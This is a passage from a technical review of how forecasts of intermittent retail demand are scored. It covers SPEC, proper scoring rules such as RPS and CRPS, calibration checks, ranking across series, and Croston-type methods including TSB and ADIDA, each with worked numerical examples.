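To avoid rewarding forecasts of zero, Prestwich and colleagues replace actual demand with mean demand in each metric. The example item has a mean demand of 0.85, so forecasts of 0, 0.85 and 1 have absolute errors of 0.85, 0 and 0.15. Forecasting the mean now gives the lowest absolute error as well as the lowest squared error, and percentage errors are defined whenever the mean is above zero.

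In their simulations, every mean-based metric they tested ranked Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and always forecasting zero last. They had chosen this in advance as the correct order because practitioners have long preferred Croston's method, and they acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

One of Prestwich and colleagues' own experiments is a reason to disagree with them. Demand was either 0 or 1, and each period had a 70% chance of repeating the previous one. Exponential smoothing had a mean squared error of 0.245 and Croston's method 0.264, which they count as a failure of squared error because it ranks the two methods in the wrong order. But always forecasting the long-run mean of 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25. Exponential smoothing did better than that because it picked up the runs of 0s and 1s. The mean-based metrics compared its forecasts with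 the overall average, so they penalised it for this improvement.

With real data, the evaluator also has to estimate the mean. Prestwich and colleagues suggest using a moving average over periods before and after each period, a regression, or the average of the whole series. The metric then compares one estimate with another, and may favour methods similar to the evaluator's. The example item's mean, estimated from 28 days, has a standard error of 0.28 units, nearly twice the 0.15-unit difference between forecasts of 0.85 and 1.

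Hewamalage and colleagues describe a related proposal by Kourentzes that compares each forecast with the average of all demand up to that period. It needs no smoothing choices, but it reacts slowly to change. If an item becomes obsolete after 100 days, its running average 100 days later is still half the old level, so a forecast that correctly dropped to zero looks like a large underestimate.

### Adding errors up over time

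All of these metrics score each period separately. They count a forecast of the right quantity one day early as wrong on both days, even though a shop that followed it would only have stored the goods overnight.

*Reframing demand forecasting* (Rožanec and Mladenić, 2021) summarises two measures based on running totals, both proposed by Wallström and Segerstedt. One counts the periods in which total demand so far exceeds the total forecast. The other, periods in stock, treats the forecast quantities as deliveries to an imaginary warehouse and measures how long they stay there, counting shortages as negative. In *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020) object that surpluses and shortages can cancel out. If demand over three days is 0, 4 and 0 and the forecasts are 2, 0 and 2, the warehouse has two units left over after the first day, is two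 short after the second and has no surplus or shortage after the third. These balances add up to zero, the same as for a perfect forecast.

Martin and colleagues therefore penalize surpluses and shortages separately. Their metric, stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs (SPEC), also treats forecasts as deliveries and demand as withdrawals. In every period, it applies a weight α₁ to each unit that customers are still waiting for and α₂ to each unit in stock. It multiplies each weight by the number of periods the unit has been owed or in stock, then averages over the horizon. Martin and colleagues recommend weights that add up to 1, and mostly use 0.75 for shortages and 0.25 for stock.

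In a worked example, customers want eight units in period 9. Models A and B differ only in their forecasts for period 8, when A forecasts eight units and B forecasts four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Root mean squared error | 3.02 | 2.39 |
| MASE | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| SPEC | 0.14 | 2.00 |

The conventional metrics rank B above A, even though B leaves four units undelivered, because they count A's early forecast as two errors of eight units. SPEC ranks A above B, which is surely more sensible for a spare part that keeps for years, though it might not be for fresh food.

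Over a single period, SPEC equals the quantile loss at level α₁ if the weights sum to 1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 it rewards a forecast of 1 for the example item, and with equal weights it rewards zero again. Over longer horizons, SPEC penalizes zero forecasts heavily because they never meet the outstanding demand. If a customer wants one unit on the first of 28 days and the forecasts never supply it, the penalties total 1 + 2 + … + 28 = 406 times α₁ before averaging. This total grows roughly with the square of time, whereas the cost of storing a real item usually grows in proportion to time, so SPEC values depend heavily on the length of the test. Martin and colleagues concede that a firm might send an urgent part by express delivery instead of leaving the customer waiting until the end of the horizon. SPEC also assumes that the firm orders exactly what the forecast says, with no safety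 stock.

Choosing SPEC instead of MASE can greatly change how forecasts compare. Rožanec and Mladenić tested several ways to forecast demand size for 516 automotive series, using the same model to predict when demand would occur. Exponential smoothing had the best MASE, 0.92, on the periods in which demand either occurred or was predicted. Repeating the most common past size had a MASE of 0.94, but its median SPEC was 95, compared with 1,343 for smoothing. Small errors in size probably accumulated in SPEC's running totals. Rožanec and Mladenić weighted shortages and stock equally, and other weights might have given a different gap.

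### When a point metric is enough

The problems with zero forecasts arise when the person who asks for a forecast wants one summary and the metric rewards another. Gneiting calls a metric consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected loss. An evaluator should either announce the metric beforehand or ask for a particular summary and use a metric consistent for that summary. Either way, a point metric is fine, and most managers can understand it.

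Some decisions need only a mean. A retailer estimating next month's revenue can multiply mean sales by the price, and uncertainty about individual items matters little if there are thousands of them. Means also add up across days and items, while medians, the best forecasts for absolute error, usually do not. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* shows that the best forecasts for percentage error need not add up either. For two independent items with the skewed distribution described earlier, these forecasts add up to 1.39, but the best forecast of the total is 2.67.

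Some researchers doubt that matching the metric to the forecast matters much in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that matching the loss used to fit a model to the one used to evaluate it is impractical, because a single forecast has many uses, and finds little evidence that doing so would change which methods do best. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports only small discrepancies between metrics in a large empirical comparison. These findings are plausible for products with high, steady sales, whose mean and median are nearly equal. But they are unreliable for items that sell on fewer than half of days, where simulations by Prestwich and colleagues show that the ranking reverses between absolute and squared error.

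Researchers also disagree about using several metrics at once. Hewamalage and colleagues report that Kolassa's commentary *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) recommends submitting a separate forecast for each metric. They add that this doesn't help a business that needs one forecast to perform reasonably well on all of them. For the example item, 0.85 is a fair compromise because it is the best of the three forecasts on squared error and second on the other two metrics.

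Absolute error, MASE and wMAPE can suit count data, because the median is the right shelf stock when a shortage and a leftover cost the same. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, therefore goes too far as a general rule in considering them "inherently unsuitable for count data". But shortages usually cost more, and Kolassa's presentation gives sound advice for most users who want a single number. It recommends squared error or a scaled version of it, with the average signed error reported beside absolute errors if those are required. For the example item, the average signed error would show that a forecast of zero falls short by 0.85 units a day.

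Even a correct mean and median leave out most of what a stock planner needs. Kolassa compares two items that both sell 0.4 units per period on average and have a median of zero. One follows a Poisson distribution and the other a negative binomial, which allows more variation. The chance of selling more than three units is 0.08% for the first and 2.6% for the second. A metric calculated only from mean or median forecasts cannot show whether the forecaster knows about this difference.

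## How is a whole predictive distribution scored?

Each period has only one outcome, so a forecaster cannot compare a forecast distribution directly with the true one. Instead, a scoring rule assigns a penalty S(P, y) to the forecast distribution P when demand turns out to be y. The forecaster with the lower average penalty over many periods did better.

For the example item, suppose a second forecaster uses a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent random events, and gets the mean of 0.85 exactly right:

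| Units demanded in a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability (%) | 60 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Poisson probability (%) | 42.7 | 36.3 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

These two forecasts have the same squared error because both have a mean of 0.85. But the Poisson forecast understates the chance of a day without demand, and it implies a six-unit day only once in twelve years, when one happens about every three weeks. Its 99% quantile is 4 instead of 6.

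### Proper scoring rules

Scoring a distribution by the probability it gave to the actual outcome can reward false certainty. For the example item, an honest forecaster would score 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415 a day on average, while one who claimed to be certain of zero demand would score 0.60.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of forecast P when the true distribution is Q. The rule is proper if

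S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Some older papers reverse the sign, so that higher scores are better. All the scores below are penalties.

The simplest case is a forecast of whether the item will sell at all. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a sale and o is 1 if the item sells and 0 if not. The true probability is 0.40, so the expected score is 0.24 + (p − 0.40)², which is lowest at p = 0.40. The Poisson forecast of 0.57 has an expected score of 0.27.

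Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that an improper scoring rule can reward severe overconfidence. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each a bell curve whose width was the spread of five weather-model runs multiplied by a factor r. Actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread implied, so r needed to be above 1. Four proper scores were best at values of r between 1.62 and 2.41, but two improper scores were best at 0.05 and 0.02. Choosing r by either improper score would have produced near-certain forecasts, when the forecasts were already overconfident at r = 1.

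### The log score and the ranked probability score

The log score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the forecast probability of the demand that occurred. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed among other demand values.

The ranked probability score (RPS) uses the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the forecast probability that demand is x or less:

RPS = Σ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², summed over x = 0, 1, 2, …

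The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if actual demand was x or less, and 0 otherwise. If two units sell, the true distribution of the example item scores 0.6² + 0.8² + (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.95 − 1)² = 1.02. Each term is a Brier score for the event "demand is x or less". The Brier score is proper, so the RPS is too. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), which scores forecasts of earthquake counts, notes that the RPS can be read in units of the counts.

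| Units demanded | Log score, truth | Log score, Poisson | RPS, truth | RPS, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 1.82 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 8.40 | 4.52 | 4.67 |
| Expected | 1.16 | 1.48 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The true distribution scores better than the Poisson forecast on both measures, but for different reasons. Days with demand for six units account for 0.27 of the 0.32 difference in expected log score. In the RPS, more than three quarters of the difference comes from the term for x = 0, so the Poisson forecast scores worse mainly because it underestimates the chance of no demand. Its poor upper tail adds little to the difference, and its RPS is only 6% worse.

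All proper scores rank the true distribution best, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a third forecast for the example item is correct except that it moves the 5% probability from six units to five. Its expected RPS is 0.635, which is better than the Poisson's and almost as good as the true distribution's. Its expected log score is infinite, because it gives zero probability to six-unit days, which do occur. A shop that needs the 99% quantile would be better off with this forecast, which gives 5, than with the Poisson, which gives 4, so the RPS is the more useful score in this case.

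Infinite log scores are a practical problem. Snyder and colleagues had to report one for the forecast of zero in every period. Infinite scores also arise when the evaluator estimates probabilities from a method's sample paths. If someone draws 200 values from the Poisson forecast, there is a 96% chance that none is a 6, in which case the estimated log score on a six-unit day is infinite instead of 8.4.

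The log score also fails when some forecasts are continuous densities and demand comes in whole numbers. A forecaster can then get as good a score as they like by putting a narrow enough spike of density on each whole number. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting challenge. So log scores from a count model can't be compared with those from a model with a continuous density above zero. Scores based on F don't have this problem.

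The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the RPS to any distribution by replacing the sum with an integral over x. For counts the two are equal, because F is constant between whole numbers. The CRPS can also be written as

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first part is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second gives credit for the forecast's own spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is just its absolute error. This puts single numbers and distributions on the same scale: the example item's best point forecast under absolute error, zero, scores 0.85, against 0.63 for the true distribution.

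An evaluator with M sample paths can estimate both parts from the draws. The usual estimate penalizes small samples, and *STIPP* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts, corrects this with a "fair" version that divides the sum of distances between draws by M(M − 1) instead of M². Without the correction, the example item's expected score would be too high by 0.003 with 200 draws, which is harmless, but by 0.063 with ten draws, which is more than the difference in expected score between the true distribution and the Poisson.

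### Scoring quantiles

The quantile score is the quantile loss from the previous section, which weights under-forecasts by τ and over-forecasts by 1 − τ. For the example item, it shows at which levels the Poisson forecast goes wrong:

| Level | True quantile | Poisson quantile | Expected score, truth | Expected score, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
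| 90% | 2 | 2 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 95% | 3 | 3 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.132 |

The Poisson forecast scores as well as the true distribution at three of these levels, but at the 99% level its score is two and a half times as high.

The CRPS is twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1, as *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (2026) states. Some researchers include the factor of 2 in the quantile score, which makes the CRPS the average of that score over all levels. The CRPS hardly reacts to the upper tail because the levels above 95% make up only a twentieth of the range and the quantile scores there are small.

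In practice, evaluators average over a few quantile levels, and their choice of levels affects which errors are penalized. Bai and Chu average over 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. For the example item, this average would penalize the Poisson forecast only for its median. Damato, Zambon and colleagues use 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%, which would also penalize it for missing the six-unit days. They leave out the lower levels because almost every method forecasts zero there.

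Researchers disagree about whether stock planners should look at the whole distribution. Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, report that Boylan and Syntetos argued in 2006 that scoring the whole distribution can mislead and that upper quantiles may suit stock control better, while Kolassa argued in 2016 that a single quantile may not be enough. The example item supports Boylan and Syntetos for a single known decision, because the difference that matters to the shop with a 99% target barely changes the RPS. But costs and lead times change, and a forecast tuned to one quantile level may be poor at others. Reporting the RPS together with the quantile score at the level the business uses addresses both concerns and takes very little extra work.

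### Checking calibration

A score ranks forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them. Calibration checks show this by comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies.

The most familiar check is interval coverage, which tests whether 50% of outcomes fall inside the 50% prediction intervals. With low counts, even a perfect forecast can fail this check. The true 25% and 75% quantiles of the example item are 0 and 1, and demand falls in that range on 80% of days. The 90% interval runs from 0 to 3 and covers 95% of days. Snyder and colleagues give this as a reason for working with complete distributions. A fairer test compares the observed coverage with the probability that the forecast assigns to the interval, which is 80% rather than 50% for the first interval.

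Even then, coverage can miss large errors. The Poisson forecast has the same 50% interval, from 0 to 1, and assigns it a probability of 79%. Observed coverage of 80% would look excellent, even though the forecast's individual probabilities for 0 and 1 are badly wrong.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution at once. For continuous data, the evaluator computes F(y) for each outcome. If the forecasts are correct, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For counts they cannot be, because the example item has only five possible outcomes and F(y) is always 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 1. The usual remedy, which Kolassa recommends for sales data, is to randomize:

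1. For an outcome y, find F(y − 1) and F(y), taking F(−1) as 0.
2. Draw a random number u evenly from the range between them.
3. Repeat for every period and plot a histogram of the values of u.

Under the true distribution, a day without demand gives a value between 0 and 0.60, a one-unit day gives one between 0.60 and 0.80, and so on. Since 60% of days have no demand, 60% of the values fall in the lowest 60% of the range, and the histogram is flat. Under the Poisson forecast, that same 60% of days gives values between 0 and 0.43, so each of the four lowest tenths of the histogram holds 14% of the values. The middle tenths hold between 5% and 8% each, and the top tenth holds 13%.

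According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a U-shaped histogram usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump-shaped one that they may be too wide. The formula printed there starts from F(y) instead of F(y − 1), which can produce values above 1. The paper also mentions a version for counts that uses no random draws, so the histogram is the same every time.

Kolassa applied the randomized PIT to forecasts, up to 100 days ahead, of 1,000 daily sales series from each of two European retailers. Poisson regression did badly. Negative binomial regression did about as well as reusing each item's past sales on the same weekday. All the methods gave too low a probability to high sales, as the Poisson forecast does for the example item.

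The probability of a sale is worth checking separately because so much depends on the zeros. Berry and West group days by forecast probability and compare it with the share of days in each group that had a sale. For one spaghetti product, they divided forecasts ranging from 30% to 80% into ten groups. A year of data gives about 36 days per group on average, so the observed share has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. The Poisson forecast's error for the example item, 57% instead of 40%, is about the smallest that would be detectable in one such group.

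A forecast can pass all these tests and still be of little use. Suppose a shop sells an item on 70% of days when builders are working nearby and on 10% of other days, and each kind of day is equally common. A forecaster who always gives a 40% chance of a sale is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who checks for builders and forecasts 70% or 10%. Only the second helps the shop decide when to stock up. The first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has a score of 0.15, where lower is better.

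Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compared four forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One knew the current state of the process and gave the correct distribution every time. Another ignored the state and always gave the long-run distribution, and the other two made errors that varied from one forecast to the next. The PIT histograms of all four were essentially flat, so they could not distinguish the first forecaster from the rest. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should aim for the sharpest (most concentrated) distributions that are still calibrated. Proper scores account for both sharpness and calibration.

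### Scoring several periods at once

The simplest way to score a forecast for h periods is to score each period separately and average the results. This leaves out how the periods are related. *STIPP* notes that the CRPS is insensitive to correlation, and the same is true of the RPS and the quantile score when applied period by period.

Suppose a forecaster has the correct distribution for each day of the example item but wrongly assumes that demand on the second day always equals demand on the first. Every per-period score would still be perfect, even though the forecaster would put the 99% quantile of the two-day total at 12 instead of 8.

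Scoring the two-day total reveals the mistake, since the expected RPS is 1.03 for the correct forecast and 1.10 for the one with repeated days. This score is also the most relevant one for a stock planner. But each series gives only one total per lead time, so a test needs many series or many starting dates.

The energy score evaluates the whole path. It has the same form as the CRPS,

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

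but X, X′ and y are now sequences of h demands, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences). Sample paths are all that is needed to estimate it. For the two-day example, the expected energy score is 1.10 for the correct forecast and 1.17 for the one with repeated days.

Wrongly assuming that demand repeats perfectly is an extreme error, and smaller ones are hard to detect from the scores. If the forecaster believed that demand repeated on a fifth of occasions, a correlation of 0.2, the energy score and the RPS of the total would each be only about 0.3% worse, even though the forecast variance of the two-day total would be 20% too high. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) uses the energy score alongside two alternatives, including the variogram score, and says that how such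 scores respond to different kinds of error remains an open question. A planner who cares about lead-time demand should therefore also look at upper quantiles of the total.

The log score can also be applied to a whole path of demands, because the probability of a path is the probability of the first demand times the probability of each later demand given those before it. Snyder and colleagues use this to score six months of car-parts demand, updating the mean after each month's actual demand. They calculate the RPS month by month in the same way and average the six results, so the average measures forecasts made one month ahead, not six. Only their separate scores for the six-month total test the longer horizon.

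### Averaging over thousands of series

One series is rarely long enough to show which forecast is better. For the example item, the difference in RPS between the true distribution and the Poisson would take about 73 days to reach twice its standard error, but M5's test period is 28 days. Evaluators therefore average over many series and must decide how much weight to give each.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that the CRPS gives more weight to series with more variable demand. If two forecasts are wrong by the same proportion and one item's demand has ten times the standard deviation, that item adds ten times as much to the average CRPS. The log score does not weight series this way. They also propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the distance between forecast and outcome by the forecast's spread and adds a term to keep the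 score proper. The scaled CRPS may be hard to use for very sparse items, because the spread is zero when every sample path is all zeros.

Unequal weights can be appropriate. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts, where weighting counties equally would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. A retailer might likewise want a product that sells a hundred a day to count more than one that sells once a month.

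Most studies of intermittent demand divide each series' score by a number calculated from its past, as MASE does, and this keeps the score proper. Dividing by another method's score over the same test period, as skill scores do, generally does not, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. But researchers use different divisors, and only some include the factor of 2, so values under similar names are not comparable. The table shows expected scores for the example item's 99% quantile, assuming a long history:

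| Study | Factor of 2 | Divisor | Truth | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damato, Zambon and colleagues | Yes | Mean absolute change between periods | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Damato, Rubattu and colleagues | Yes | Score of the historical quantile on past data | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| *Automobile demand forecasting* | No | Mean absolute change, periods with demand only | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The figures in the last row assume that *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) averages the absolute changes from the previous period into each period with demand. The ratio between the scores of the true distribution and the Poisson is the same in every row, but the scores themselves differ between rows by a factor of more than 30. With the divisor that Damato, Rubattu and colleagues use, a score of 1 means the forecast did as well as the item's own historical quantile did on past data. When the divisor is the mean absolute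 change, a score of 0.08 means little without another method's score to compare it with.

Some researchers avoid choosing a divisor by ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) show in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* that this can select the wrong model, however many series there are.

The example item shows why. On a day without a six-unit order, the true 99% quantile of 6 scores slightly worse than the Poisson's 4, because it is further above demand. On a six-unit day, the Poisson's penalty is 1.98 and the truth's is zero. The Poisson forecast therefore wins on every series whose test period happens to contain no six-unit day. If thousands of items had exactly this demand, the results would be:

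| Test periods | Series on which Poisson wins | Mean rank, truth | Mean rank, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.26 |
| 12 | 54% | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 28 | 24% | 1.24 | 1.76 |

With 6 or 12 test periods, as in the Auto and RAF data, choosing by mean rank selects the wrong distribution. Choosing by mean score selects the right one for every number of test periods (0.052 against 0.132), because the mean includes how much worse the Poisson scores on the few series where it fails.

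Corani and colleagues found the same pattern in 100,000 simulated test sets, where they compared the true bell curve with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. On the 99% quantile score, the narrower curve had the better mean rank when each test set had 4 or 28 observations, and the true curve did only when it had 100. The true curve had the better mean score at every length. On the CRPS, the true curve had both the better mean rank and the better mean score at every length, because CRPS values are much less skewed than those of a high quantile score.

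They then compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on real data. For the 99.5% quantile in M5, the Poisson had the better mean rank at every test length up to 28 days. For the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better mean rank in short tests and the negative binomial in longer ones. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score for both quantiles, at every test length and with each of three divisors. Nobody knows the true distribution of these series, but the change in mean rank as the test period grows is good evidence that the short tests were misleading. For the 75% and 83.5% quantiles, the Poisson did better on both criteria.

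The same weakness affects other summaries that give little weight to rare large losses. Corani and colleagues include such summaries as the median score, the share of series on which a method wins, and averages of ratios to a reference method. Snyder and colleagues' log scores for lead-time totals may have a similar problem, because the researchers used a trimmed mean to limit the effect of a few extreme cases. In stock control, those cases may be the unexpectedly large orders that the upper tail is supposed to cover.

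Corani and colleagues recommend the mean scaled score, checked with at least two divisors. They found that the divisor made no difference, but they tested only two candidate distributions, and it could well matter more between methods that are closer together. They also leave open how to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. With tens of thousands of series, even very small differences tend to be significant under the usual Diebold–Mariano test.

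## What do Croston's method and its successors forecast, and what do they leave out?

SAP and other business software include Croston's method, the standard method for forecasting intermittent demand. It estimates how large demands are and how often they occur, then combines the two into one number, the mean demand per period. Later methods correct some of its faults but still produce a single number, so neither they nor Croston's method produce a distribution that a proper scoring rule could score.

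### The objection to exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing moves its forecast f a fraction α of the way towards the latest demand y after every period:

f ← f + α(y − f)

The fraction α is the smoothing constant, which forecasters rarely set above 0.3 for intermittent series. The forecast jumps after each demand and then falls until the next one. Croston objected in 1972 that businesses tend to reorder just after a demand, because it has reduced their stock, so they order when the forecast is highest.

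Syntetos (2001), in *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand*, sets out the calculation. If customers want μ units exactly every m periods, the forecast just after a demand settles at

αμ / (1 − (1 − α)^m).

For a demand of two units every four periods and α = 0.2, this is 0.68 units per period, compared with a true mean of 0.50. If demand instead occurs at random, with probability 1/m in each period, the average overestimate just after a demand is α(m − 1), or 60% for the same item. Croston warned that a firm could end up holding as much as double the stock it needed, even when demand came in constant quantities at fixed intervals.

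Exponential smoothing tends to forecast too high just after a demand and too low just before one. How much this matters depends on when a firm places its orders. If mean demand is constant, these errors cancel out on average over all periods, so a shop that reviews its stock every Monday, whether or not anything has sold, would not systematically order too much.

### Separate estimates of size and interval

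Croston's solution was to smooth the sizes of demands and the intervals between them separately. Let z be the estimated size and T the estimated interval. When demand y occurs, d periods after the previous demand, the updates are:

z ← z + α(y − z)

T ← T + α(d − T)

forecast = z/T

The estimates don't change after a period without demand. If demand occurs in every period, the estimated interval T stays at 1 and the method is the same as exponential smoothing.

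Suppose the estimates start at a size of 2 units and an interval of 4 periods, so the forecast is 0.50 units per period. The item last sold in the period just before the record begins. It then has no demand for two periods, demand for four units in the third, and none for the next five. With α = 0.2, the demand in the third period changes the size estimate to 2 + 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 2.4 and the interval estimate to 4 + 0.2 × (3 − 4) = 3.8. The forecast becomes 2.4/3.8 = 0.63 and stays there through the five empty periods.

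### The bias and its correction

Syntetos and Boylan, in *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates*, found a mistake in Croston's derivation that this forecast is right on average. He treated the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. If the estimated interval is 2 periods half the time and 6 the other half, it averages 4, which implies one demand every four periods. But the forecasts divide by 2 and by 6, and the average of 1/2 and 1/6 is 1/3, or one demand every three periods.

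Syntetos gives an extreme example with α = 1, so that each forecast uses only the latest size and interval. An item with a mean size of 6 and a mean interval of 3 has a mean demand of 2 units per period, but Croston's forecasts average 3.3. For ordinary smoothing constants, the method overestimates demand by a proportion of roughly

α/(2 − α) × (1 − 1/m).

This is 8.3% for α = 0.2 and a mean interval of four periods.

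The usual correction multiplies the forecast by 1 − α/2, where α is the smoothing constant for the interval. In the worked case, it lowers the forecast from 0.63 to 0.57. Syntetos first derived a factor that depends on the interval, then simplified it by assuming a very long interval. The simplified factor therefore corrects too much when intervals are short, and leaves the forecast too low by a proportion of α/(2m), where m is the mean interval in periods. With α = 0.2, the forecast is 2.5% too low for a mean interval of four periods and 10% too low for an item that sells in every period, for which Croston's original forecast is unbiased.

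With this smoothing constant, the corrected version is less biased only if the mean interval is longer than 1.9 periods. Its mean squared error can still be lower at shorter intervals, which is why the cut-off for choosing between the two methods is an ADI of 1.32. Multiplying all the forecasts by 0.9 also reduces their variance by 19%.

Teunter and Sani (2009), in *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method*, compared the simple correction with a version that depends on the interval, (1 − α/2)z/(T − α/2), which gives 0.58 in the worked case. The average absolute bias was 5% for the simple correction and 1% for the interval-dependent version. The simple correction had the lowest mean squared error, but they argue that stock planners should consider the less biased version, because bias in the mean distorts both expected lead-time demand and safety stock.

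On real data, correcting the bias made little difference to squared error. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, tested these methods on the RAF parts, whose demand in the test period averaged 1.34 units a month. Croston's method overestimated demand by 0.41 units and the corrected version by 0.16, yet their mean squared errors differed by less than 1%. (The captions of the paper's results tables appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the description in its text.) Croston's overestimate was 31% of mean demand, but the formula gives a bias of at most 11% for the smoothing constant they used, so some of the error must have another cause, possibly that demand for some parts had declined or stopped.

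### Lowering the forecast when nothing sells

Croston's forecast cannot fall while an item is not selling, so if the machine that uses a part goes out of service, the forecast stays at its last value indefinitely. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, consider this a more serious fault than the bias. They cite a petrochemical company where 54% of the parts in stock had gone five years without demand.

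Their method, TSB, replaces the interval with p, the estimated probability of demand in a period. It updates p after every period and the size z only after a demand:

p ← p + β(o − p), where o is 1 if demand occurred and 0 if not

z ← z + α(y − z)

forecast = p × z

The table continues the worked case, with a starting probability of 0.25 and both constants set to 0.2. Each forecast is made at the end of the period.

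| Period | Demand | Exponential smoothing | Croston | Croston, corrected | TSB probability | TSB forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
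| 6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

TSB is unbiased over all periods if demand is constant, but it brings back the problem Croston set out to solve. Just after a demand, the estimated probability of demand is too high by a proportion β(m − 1) on average. With β = 0.2 and a mean interval m of four periods, that is 60%, the same as for exponential smoothing.

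A smaller β reduces the problem. Babai and colleagues note that TSB updates the probability m times as often as Croston's method updates the interval, so β should be roughly m times smaller than Croston's constant. With β = 0.05, the overestimate just after a demand falls to 15%, but the forecast also reacts more slowly. In the worked case, the forecast would fall from 0.63 after the third period to 0.49 after the eighth. Much of TSB's steep fall in the table is therefore due to the large β used there.

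Simulations by Teunter and colleagues favoured TSB, including when demand declined or stopped suddenly. The advantage largely disappeared on real data. Babai and colleagues selected 469 automotive items and 190 RAF parts whose average demand had fallen steadily from one block of months to the next, and TSB's forecasts were not considerably better than those of Croston's method. This is less surprising for the automotive items because none had a mean interval between demands above two months, which meant that Croston's method also updated its estimates often.

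Babai and colleagues also found that choosing smoothing constants separately for each item made forecasts much worse than using one set for all items. For the RAF parts, choosing them separately raised the mean squared error of every smoothing method by 13% to 15%. A single part has too few demands to show which constants suit it.

### Forecasting in longer periods

Another way to deal with zeros is to add up demand over longer periods before forecasting. Nikolopoulos, Syntetos and colleagues (2010), in *An aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach (ADIDA) to forecasting*, divide the record into equal, non-overlapping blocks, forecast the next block's total, and spread it over the individual periods. In the worked case, two blocks of four periods have totals of 4 and 0. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.2, starting from 2 units per block, gives a forecast of 2.4 after the first block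 and 1.92 after the second, or 0.48 units per period. If the blocks are as long as the lead time, the block forecast is the lead-time total, but there are fewer observations, as described earlier. Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, used software that sets the block length to the item's mean interval. On the RAF parts, ADIDA had a lower RMSSE than TSB for a 12-month horizon (0.601 against 0.624), but a slightly higher one for three months (0.466 against 0.456).

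### A mean rate for every future period

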